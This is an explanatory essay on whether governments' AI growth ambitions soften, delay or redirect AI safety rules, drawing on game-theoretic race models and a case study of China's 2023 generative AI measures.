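# National industrial policy and the strictness of AI safety rules

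## What are industrial policy and AI safety rules, and what makes a rule strict?

Governments want to grow the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and limit the technology's dangers. Often the same officials work on both aims, and sometimes a single law covers both. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, combines support for AI companies with duties on them. The aims can conflict, because a test that keeps a dangerous model off the market also delays domestic companies. A common worry is that governments counting on AI for growth or national power will write weaker safety rules, apply them later, or aim them at other dangers. Checking whether that happens requires fairly exact definitions, because "industrial policy", "safety" and "strict" can each be defined in several ways.

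### Industrial policy and its goals

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up a chosen industry, through targets, subsidies, procurement, permits, trade measures or lighter regulation. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) stress that a government promoting one activity is also choosing not to promote another, usually without saying so. Their definition includes services and research as well as manufacturing, so it covers both AI models and the chips that run them.

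The OECD's *Industrial Policy Handbook* sorts industrial policy tools into those that help companies produce, such as grants, tax breaks, training and public research, and those that shape what customers buy, such as public purchasing and product standards. Most of the main tools for AI appear in either Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which covers eight jurisdictions up to August 2026, or *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

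| Tool | An AI example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | China's 2017 AI Development Plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, ending in world leadership | CERRE |
| Subsidies | Singapore committed S$150 million to an Enterprise Compute Initiative | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Public inputs | India's public computing portal reported more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, by March 2026 | Prabhakar and colleagues |
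| Procurement | The UK accepted an action plan that covers the state's own use of AI | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Permits | The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a pillar on infrastructure, which includes quicker permits for data centres | CERRE |
| Trade measures | The US changed its export controls on advanced chips several times in 2025 | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Lighter regulation | A January 2025 US executive order called for removing barriers to AI development | Prabhakar and colleagues |

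The last row causes a problem because Juhász and colleagues also count exemptions from specific regulations among the tools. If a weakened safety rule is itself industrial policy, then "industrial policy weakens safety rules" is true by definition, and testing it is uninformative. The solution is to establish the growth goal from other evidence, such as a plan, a budget or a speech, before looking at what happened to the rules.

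Governments also want different things from AI. Japan wants growth, and its strategy links AI to demographic pressure and productivity. Chinese policymakers in 2017 thought their country lagged behind and wanted to catch up. The US Action Plan seeks dominance in what it describes as a race, and it gives national security a leading place. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 emphasizes self-reliance and calls to "win the battle" for core technologies such as integrated circuits.

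These goals may affect safety rules differently. A government that wants hospitals and factories to adopt AI has a reason to keep rules that make AI trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. A government that wants its laboratories to overtake a rival's has a reason to keep the rules on them light. A security goal could well add duties, since a model that helps attackers also endangers the state. These are expectations, and actual cases may differ.

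### Comparing governments on three levels

CERRE offers a framework for comparing whole governments, starting from their objectives. The same six recur everywhere: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, industrial policy, managing AI's effects on society, and national security together with digital sovereignty. Governments differ in which objective they put first when two conflict.

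The next level covers the tools a state can use. A state can control AI directly, mainly by regulating it, and it can influence how much power private companies hold, for instance through competition law. CERRE plots these on two axes and places each government in one of four quadrants. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's aims, however large they are. The EU combines strong control with concentrated private power that its rules try to balance. US federal policy, in CERRE's reading, has moved towards the Chinese position since mid-2025. The last level is geopolitical and covers whether a government wants common rules with others, and with whom.

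CERRE's framework is useful because it lists harm prevention and industrial policy as competitors and leaves open which one prevails. Its control axis is less useful, because a state can use tight control over AI to promote it as easily as to restrain it. CERRE places China high on control, for example, but calls risk regulation there "subsidiary". Amazon and Microsoft, among others, supported the study, though CERRE says its supporters bear no responsibility for it. This support is a reason to be more cautious about the study's advice to the EU (moderate state control, more competition) than about its framework.

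### Safety rules

A safety rule is a legal duty or official commitment meant to prevent harm from AI systems, from discrimination and fraud to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues sort the harms of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control) and systemic risks (lost jobs, weakened human autonomy). They deliberately left out bias and privacy, which their 2025 edition covered, so discrimination has to be added to their list. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a largely Chinese-written report with international contributors, uses five areas, one of which is the integrity of information.

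Rules about information are hard to classify as safety rules. Rules on what an AI system may say, especially about politics, are content control, which is central to Chinese AI regulation. Chinese instruments often combine duties that protect people from fraud, such as labeling fake videos, with duties that protect the government, such as suppressing dissent. Each provision therefore has to be classified separately, by whom it protects and from what.

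Some scholars prefer a narrower definition. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) reserves the word "regulation" for binding legal rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation tested on five jurisdictions, takes a similar approach because people who mistake voluntary guidance for law will think they are protected when they aren't. That danger is real, but a definition that excludes official commitments would miss much of what governments have done about the most serious risks. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for advanced AI was still voluntary in early 2026. The wider definition works as long as one records whether each rule is binding.

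### The five parts of strictness

Strictness is how demanding a rule is. It has five parts:

- Legal force. Does the rule bind, or does it recommend? Singapore's AI frameworks go into great practical detail, and companies may ignore them without penalty.
- Coverage. Which companies, systems and places fall under it?
- Risks addressed. A rule on biased hiring software does nothing about cyberattack.
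- Date of application. A law on the books may demand nothing for years.
- Enforcement. Who checks, with what powers, and what happens to violators? *Comparing Apples to Oranges* lists reporting duties, outside audits and liability, and then fines, criminal charges and orders that halt a system.

Legal force is different from enforcement. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute that lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but it sets no fines for companies.

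When a rule describes the AI models it covers in words, an agency can reduce its coverage by reading the description more narrowly, without changing the text. This is harder to notice than a legislature raising a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI models do so by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. South Korea's definition of high-performance AI, by contrast, includes a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

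AI safety regulation can be softened, delayed or redirected. Softening a rule means making it demand less, cover fewer parties or carry weaker penalties. Delaying a rule means adopting or applying it later than planned, without changing what it demands. Redirecting regulation means moving regulatory effort from one risk to another.

Suppose a country requires developers of large AI models to submit each one to a government laboratory before release. The laboratory checks whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Ten companies fall under the rule, and each releases two models a year. The legislature then considers three amendments.

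| Part | Original rule | Softened | Delayed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Same | Same | Same |
| Coverage | Ten companies | Two largest companies | Same | Same |
| Risks addressed | Biological weapons, cyberattack | Same | Same | Cyberattack only, with all the staff |
| Date of application | January 2028 | Same | January 2030 | Same |
| Enforcement | Fine of 5% of revenue | Same | Same | Same |

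The softened rule leaves 16 models a year untested indefinitely, while the delay leaves 20 a year untested for two years, or 40 in all. The delay therefore lets through more untested models in total until the middle of 2030, and the softened rule lets through more after that. This count is a little misleading, because the softened rule still covers the two largest developers, whose models are probably the most useful to an attacker, while the delay exempts them for two years. The redirected rule tests all 20 models every year, but its tests would never detect a model that can help design a pathogen. A government could also soften the same rule in other ways, for example by cutting the fine to a token sum (enforcement) or turning the duty into advice (legal force).

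Real amendments mix these changes. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's July 2026 revision of its AI Act delayed key duties, eased requirements for some categories of business and added new prohibitions.

### Why one score will not do

A strictness score for each country would be a convenient way to compare AI safety rules with the size of national AI ambitions. Environmental economists have built similar scores for environmental rules. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* offers a composite index covering the 1990s to 2012 that agrees fairly well with other measures, though it is admittedly a simplification. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, are more doubtful. They name obstacles including multidimensionality (rules differ in many respects at once) and simultaneity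 (rules and industries shape each other).

Both obstacles are worse for AI, and China is an example. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes its rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) as strict, because developers must register models, pass security assessments and follow content guidelines before public release. CERRE, however, finds that Chinese AI policy is not overly concerned with the technology's adverse effects. Both judgments can be right if a country can be strict on speech and lax on accidents, and a single score would hide that difference.

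Prabhakar and colleagues grade national policy from 1 to 5 in five categories and, by default, average the grades with equal weight. A country that gets 1 for risk governance, 5 for innovation and 3 in the other categories scores 3, the same as a country that gets 3 in every category. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues report the category results separately. The average is also a flawed guide to whether growth goals weaken safety rules, because one of the five categories rewards innovation and growth programmes. A bigger industrial policy could therefore raise a country's score while its safety rules got worse.

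How much governments write about a risk doesn't show how strict their rules are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that graded over 1,000 documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they discuss each of 24 risks. These grades measure attention, so a long bill that never passed can outscore a one-sentence ban that is in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, also warns that the collection consists mostly of US government documents.

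### What would have happened otherwise

Even with a perfect measure of strictness, the hardest problem would be telling whether a growth goal had softened a rule. That depends on whether the government would otherwise have adopted a stricter one, which nobody can observe. A country with an ambitious AI plan and a weak safety law may have weakened the law for the sake of the plan. It may equally never have wanted a strong law, or may have lacked the engineers to enforce one. Juhász and colleagues describe the same problem in research on industrial policy, where simple correlations cannot distinguish governments that serve the public from governments that serve lobbyists because the data look alike in both cases. Even a strict rule might have been stricter without the growth goal.

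The EU's delay shows that growth motives can be hard to separate from practical ones. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the Commission's reform package promised businesses up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029, which suggests a growth motive. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also unlikely to be ready before late 2026, which would have been a reason to delay even without a growth agenda.

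Some evidence is stronger than correlation. Successive drafts come closest to showing what rule might otherwise have been adopted, because a strict early draft proves that someone in government was prepared to propose the stricter rule. That draft may have been a bargaining position, so it doesn't prove that the rule would have passed. Drafts also show which institutions wanted which provisions. In the EU case, the Parliament and the member states' Council restored some obligations that the Commission had proposed to drop.

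Which ministry made the decision also helps show why a rule was loosened. In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. If a duty shrinks after the NDRC joins the drafting, industrial policy is a more likely reason than if the CAC trimmed the duty alone. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, since officials pick ones that will sound good to their audience, but a reason that embarrasses the speaker deserves some weight.

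Timing is mostly useful for ruling out explanations. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025, six months before the AI Action Plan appeared, so the plan cannot have caused the revocation. The ambition behind the plan still could have, because it arrived with Trump that same month. A convincing case that industrial policy loosened a rule would need a stricter earlier draft, a request for the change from the officials in charge of growth, and no other relevant change in between, such as in the available standards or the evidence about the risk.

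### The three main jurisdictions

China steers AI through state plans and regulates it through targeted rules, many from the CAC. It had no general AI law as of August 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so presidents set the direction by executive order while states such as California write many of the binding rules. The European Union has one broad binding law, the AI Act. Its duties depend on how risky a system is and take effect in stages.

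## How could a growth goal change a safety rule?

A growth goal changes a safety rule only when someone acts on it. A minister may strike out a clause, or a company may threaten to leave, and either can weaken the rule. A regulator may make the rule stricter because they think hospitals won't buy AI they don't trust. A government's wish for growth is therefore not enough to predict whether its safety rules will become weaker or stricter.

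### Routes that weaken rules

The best-known way a growth goal could weaken a safety rule is through competition between states. If one country requires its companies to pass safety tests and another doesn't, the second country's companies release their products sooner. The first government loosens its tests to keep up, the second loosens any rules it still has, and the result is a race to the bottom. People often confuse two versions of this argument. In one, governments compete for companies that can move abroad. In the other, companies stay at home and each government fears that its rival's companies will get ahead.

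Research mostly does not support the version of the theory in which companies can relocate. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviewed studies of labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. A race requires companies to move because rules differ, and governments to write rules to influence those moves. The review found that both conditions hold only rarely. Domestic politics more often produces a patchwork of standards, and where rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonization or imitation. These findings are less relevant to the version in which companies stay put, because the fields reviewed seldom have the military stakes that governments attach to AI.

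Governments also protect national champions, the home companies they hope will lead in technology, and so come to see a cost to the champion as a cost to the nation. CERRE notes that a state can monitor a few powerful companies more easily than many small ones, but that it also has less of a power advantage over them and becomes vulnerable to capture, which means regulating for the companies' benefit. According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, the French AI developer Mistral partly achieved this in the EU. Companies lobby even without a national growth plan, but a plan strengthens their argument.

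*AI regulation* (Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a "local game" with four steps. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. In the last step, a company can withdraw from the market. A government that expects companies to withdraw has a reason to write a milder rule at the start. Some governments accept the loss. China, for example, lost Google and Meta because they would not comply with its censorship laws. A government whose growth plan depends on foreign models or foreign-owned data centres would find that loss harder to accept.

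The last way a growth goal could weaken safety rules is by giving one part of the government a reason to oppose them. Governments usually put an economic ministry or planning agency in charge of a growth plan, with a budget and a say in the rules that others draft. That ministry may push for weaker rules even if nobody there wants dangerous products, because compliance costs affect its own targets while accidents are another agency's responsibility. This is plausible but hard to observe, because ministries rarely publish their arguments with each other.

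### Routes that strengthen rules

Smuha (2021) argued in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that countries competing in AI will also compete through their rules for it. A hospital or a bank usually can't judge for itself whether an AI system is safe. A rule that guarantees a minimum level of safety lets it buy with more confidence, and legal certainty lets developers invest without guessing what the law will require. This speeds adoption, which helps growth. But Smuha acknowledged that competition through rules could also end in a race to the bottom.

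Strict standards can favour home companies too. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to build several versions, a pattern called the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, moved to USB-C charging everywhere after the EU required it. A country that regulates early can therefore spread requirements that its own companies already meet. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that "discriminatory" rules in allied countries weaken US AI companies, though this doesn't prove that those countries meant to discriminate. It is also uncertain whether the Brussels effect will hold for AI, since Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have responded to European rules by delaying or skipping some launches there.

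Fear of an accident is the third reason for a growth-minded government to be strict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one anonymous comment that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Three Mile Island was the US nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The comment is one person's opinion about companies, but a government whose economic plans depend on AI has the same motive, and it can also require careless companies to follow safety rules.

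### The race as a game between two states

A small game shows how these routes combine. Two states each choose strict or lax safety rules. If both are strict, both get 0. If only one is lax, it gains an advantage *a*, perhaps in market share or military technology, and its rival loses the same amount. Each lax state also causes expected harm *h* to both states, because accidents and misuse cross borders. Suppose *a* is 3 and *h* is 2. The last row of the table adds a trust gain *t* of 1.5 for the extra adoption a state gets by being strict.

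| A state's choice | Its payoff if the rival is strict | Its payoff if the rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | −*a* − *h* = −5 |
| Lax | *a* − *h* = 1 | −2*h* = −4 |
| Strict, with a trust gain | *t* = 1.5 | *t* − *a* − *h* = −3.5 |

If we leave trust aside for now, a state does better by being lax against a strict rival if *a* − *h* is more than 0, and against a lax rival if −2*h* is more than −*a* − *h*. Both conditions mean that *a* exceeds *h*. With these numbers it does, so each state does better by being lax whatever the other does. Both choose lax and end at −4, although both could have had 0 by being strict. The advantage moves from one state to the other, so it adds nothing to their total. Each lax state does 4 units of harm in all but bears only 2 of them.

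With the trust gain, being lax is better only if *a* exceeds *h* + *t*. Here *a* is 3 and *h* + *t* is 3.5, so being strict is now better whatever the rival does, and both states end at 1.5. Any trust gain above 1 would have been enough. The rivalry is as intense as before, but a modest change in one number has reversed its effect on the rules.

Most of the routes above change one of these numbers. National champions and investors who can leave raise *a*, because a government has more to lose by being strict alone. Home-friendly standards lower *a* or raise *t*. Fear of a discrediting accident raises *h*. A powerful economic ministry instead changes the weight given to each number. If it counts only half of the expected harm, being lax becomes the better choice once *a* exceeds 2.5, so the state returns to lax rules even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The size of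 *a* depends on how much strict rules disadvantage a country in practice, and critics of the race argument doubt that lax rules produce a lasting lead.

### What the game leaves out

More than two states have AI ambitions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied a similar problem among AI laboratories, which choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the calibrated version, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact figures. Adding labs makes each of them race harder. If one lab slows down alone,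 its rivals slow down by less, and most of the benefit is lost.

In Gan's model, forcing every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%. If states resemble labs in this respect, a government could impose a rule that looks strict and still leave most of the danger in place.

States also set their rules more than once. Suppose the two states in the table (without the trust gain) set them every year, and each promises to stay strict until the other is lax, then to be lax forever. Compared with keeping the deal, breaking it gains a state 1 this year and loses it 4 in every later year. That is worthwhile only for a government that values next year's payoffs at less than a fifth of this year's. The promise works only if each state can see what the other is doing, and both being lax remains a stable outcome if neither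 trusts the other to begin with.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a fuller version with two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow as the gap widens. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern neither firm gains by leaving. When the hazard is high, mutual pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reports that when disaster risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition.

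Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and restraint becomes easier when players also count wider social losses. Governments presumably count some of those losses, which is a reason for mild optimism that states can show restraint.

Starting positions matter as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. One state may have a lead, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations come out of the model:

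- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it values winning.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause if the other does, so the outcome turns on trust.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, since cutting corners is its only chance of catching up.

In the last situation, two governments with equal ambition adopt opposite rules, so the size of a government's AI plans isn't enough to predict its rules. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, and the paper defends such a moratorium. The paper's conclusion depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. It cites polls and expert statements as signs that this belief is growing, but these are indirect evidence of what governments believe.

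The expected harm *h* is a guess. In the game without trust, a government is lax if it estimates *h* at 2 and strict if it estimates *h* at 4. A frightening test result could therefore lead a government to tighten its rules even if its growth goal stayed the same.

Real decision-makers may not calculate like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.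 The planned tests found nothing significant, and these patterns come from later, exploratory analysis of 338 people, none of them acting for a government. But if officials react the same way, news of a rival's deregulation could influence them more than a risk assessment.

### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a regulator should interfere in an AI race. In their model, developers need a certain number of steps to win a large prize, and they earn smaller sums along the way. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A regulator may also catch them in any round, and they then earn nothing for that round. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and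 then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers imitate whoever earns more.

If the prize is close and large, it far outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share the prize, and each one's average payoff per round can be set to 1. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish *s* times faster, so each averages *s*(1 − *p*). Both therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 2*s*(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets almost nothing.

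Whether imitation leads to safety depends on what each strategy earns against both kinds of opponent. Safety earns 1 + 0 and unsafe development earns 3*s*(1 − *p*), so safety spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues get three zones:

- When the setback risk is above 0.78, developers choose safety without a rule.
- When it is between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all gain from safety but drift into unsafe development, so a rule helps.
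- When it is below 0.33, the racers are better off being fast, and a safety rule lowers their welfare.

At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers average 1 each and two unsafe ones average 0.6 each. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival averages 1.2, so each has a reason to abandon the safe arrangement. This is the same trap as in the two-state game. The middle zone grows with more developers in the race, because it is more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins.

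If the prize is far off, however, income along the way matters more than winning, safe strategies do well, and the chance of getting caught becomes the main influence on behaviour. There is also a middle zone in this case, but developers there are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues found that weaker monitoring raises welfare.

A government could use this model to justify light rules by arguing that its industry is in the low-risk zone or that the prize is distant. The weak point is that the model measures welfare by the racers' own average payoff. Han and colleagues tested a version in which racers share the damage from a setback, and the thresholds in the short race stayed the same. But the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Counting that harm would make safety the better outcome at lower setback risks too, so rules would help over a wider range.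 The model is more useful as a warning that the case for a rule depends on the risk and on how near the prize is, since governments know little about either.

### Weak rules on the wrong companies

A government that wants to spare its model developers may instead put safety duties on the companies that adapt the models for hospitals, banks or schools. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can leave products less safe than they would be with no rule.

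Their model has a general developer, which builds an AI model with some level of safety, and a specialist, which can raise that level before selling the product. Raising safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two companies share it. If they split it evenly and there is no safety rule, each adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.19.

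Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer stops investing in safety because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the safety work but still makes a tiny profit (0.005), so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. Final safety is 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 reached without regulation.

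The loss of safety in this example is small, and the shift of costs onto the specialist is much larger. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any division of revenue in which both companies get a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires in this way. Safety drops more when the developer has the bigger share. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, so the risk comes from floors set slightly below it.

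Floors on both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, but a promise can't guarantee that, so both gain when the law requires it. A growth goal could therefore also produce a stricter rule, since companies may ask for regulation that binds their business partners.

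The model assumes that safer products earn more. That's reasonable for a medical tool whose errors drive customers away, but less so for catastrophic risks, whose victims are mostly not customers. A developer might invest little in preventing those risks with or without a rule. The backfiring effect also requires a developer that foresees how the specialist will respond to the law. The model is still a reason to check which companies a rule covers before counting it as strict.

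### Rivalry that splits the world's rules

In the models so far, each government chooses between more safety and less. Lancieri and colleagues consider a wider set of outcomes in their "global game", in which governments compete for AI investment and companies exploit differences between their rules (regulatory arbitrage). Countries might keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. They might harmonize their rules, as competition authorities have partly done for merger reviews, because large companies find conflicting demands expensive. One large market might impose its standard on everyone through the Brussels effect. Or each country might insist on its own rules, so that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

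Lancieri and colleagues expect strategic fragmentation. Governments will guard their independence where they think it matters most, such as in computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere, perhaps within blocs of allies. A growth goal would then make countries' rules diverge without necessarily weakening them. China's controls on foreign AI systems and training data, for example, are strict and also serve its aim of building a sovereign AI industry. The framework has no numerical payoffs, so it can't show how likely each outcome is. Lancieri and colleagues see the real danger as harmonization on terms that companies have written for themselves.

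## Did China soften its AI rules to catch up after ChatGPT?

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI. The final version, published in July, was less strict. China had fallen behind in a technology it planned to lead, and its economy was weak, so it looks as if the government softened a safety rule to help growth. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe the change as part of a longer cycle. They argue that Beijing loosens its control of technology companies when it feels weak, because it needs them for growth, and tightens it when it feels strong.

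### Loose, tight, loose

The cycle depends on how confident China's leaders are in the country's technology and how well the economy is doing. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into eras, three of which had ended by early 2025.

The "Go-Go Era" began in July 2017 with the New Generation AI Development Plan. The economy was growing by about 6.5% a year, and leaders thought state planning could close the gap with the United States in AI, as it had helped to do in 5G. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the US share of 38%. Chinese governments were already creating an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the plan steered this money towards AI, including in inland regions that private investors avoided. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the effort, and the CAC had only a marginal role.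 Regulation was light, but *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) points out that the plan also set a timetable for writing AI rules up to 2030.

The "Crackdown Era" ran from early 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up. Growth fell to 2.3% in 2020 and rebounded to 8.4% in 2021. Regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC became the main regulator of algorithms and led the drafting of two binding rules:

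- The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, require platforms to let users switch off personalized feeds. They bar excessive price discrimination and protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They also tell platforms to spread "positive energy".
- The rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023. They require labels on content that could mislead people, make users register under their real names, and forbid fake news.

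Sheehan finds that controlling information is a central aim of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media). The recommendation rules also created a registry in which developers describe how they trained an algorithm and submit a security self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has reused this registry in every major AI rule since. The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT appeared.

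ChatGPT's release began the "Catch-Up Era", which lasted until early 2025. It showed that Chinese developers were behind, and new US export controls threatened their supply of chips. China's economy grew 3.1% in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Property investment fell by 10%, and protests against pandemic lockdowns had just shaken the leadership. Singer and Sheehan argue that these pressures made Beijing willing to give up some control in return for growth. Their main evidence is the 2023 rules on generative AI.

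### The April draft and the July rules

The CAC issued the draft alone on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures, on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. DigiChina, a Stanford project, translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the final text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

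| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; research and in-house use are exempt |
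| Security assessment before launch | Every public service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model (no deadline), and report it to the authorities |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service for illegal or unethical use | Warn the user, or limit, suspend or end service, for illegal use only; report it |
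| Profiling users from their inputs | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Heaviest penalty where other laws set none | Suspension or termination, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

Under the draft, a provider broke the rule if its chatbot gave false information, such as the wrong year for a treaty, but under the final text it complies if it took effective measures against such errors. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict liability towards a negligence standard.

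This is the most famous of the changes, but it is weak evidence of a growth motive. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and nobody could guarantee that all of it was true, so even a regulator indifferent to growth would have had to rewrite the clause. The other rows of the table are stronger evidence, because they show regulators narrowing duties that companies could have met, such as not profiling users and trying to stop adults as well as children from becoming dependent on a chatbot.

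The change in coverage matters most for catastrophic risk, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it reaches the public. A company may now build a model of any capability and use it internally without falling under these rules. But part of the change may be clarification, since the Chinese sentence in the draft can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. In their clause-by-clause comparison, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng say the draft left the meaning of "public" unclear. They also note that China's recommendation and deep synthesis rules have no such exemption for business use, so the final text was narrower than those rules in this respect.

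Dropping the fine matters less than dropping the power to terminate a service, though the authorities can still suspend one. The fine was capped at about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu, and violators still face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law where those apply.

Some provisions became stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities. They must also supply technical and data support during inspections. Sun and Zeng interpret this as handing over actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions. The CAC can also have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Generated content must still uphold "core socialist values", and the rules now also forbid content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. None of the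 softened provisions in the table gave chatbots more freedom to discuss politics.

### Who wanted a lighter text

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Companies lobbied more quietly. According to Singer and Sheehan, Baidu sought similar changes, having released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group of users only a month before the draft appeared. Sun and Zeng say Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii and others also lobbied, as did research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The final text adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

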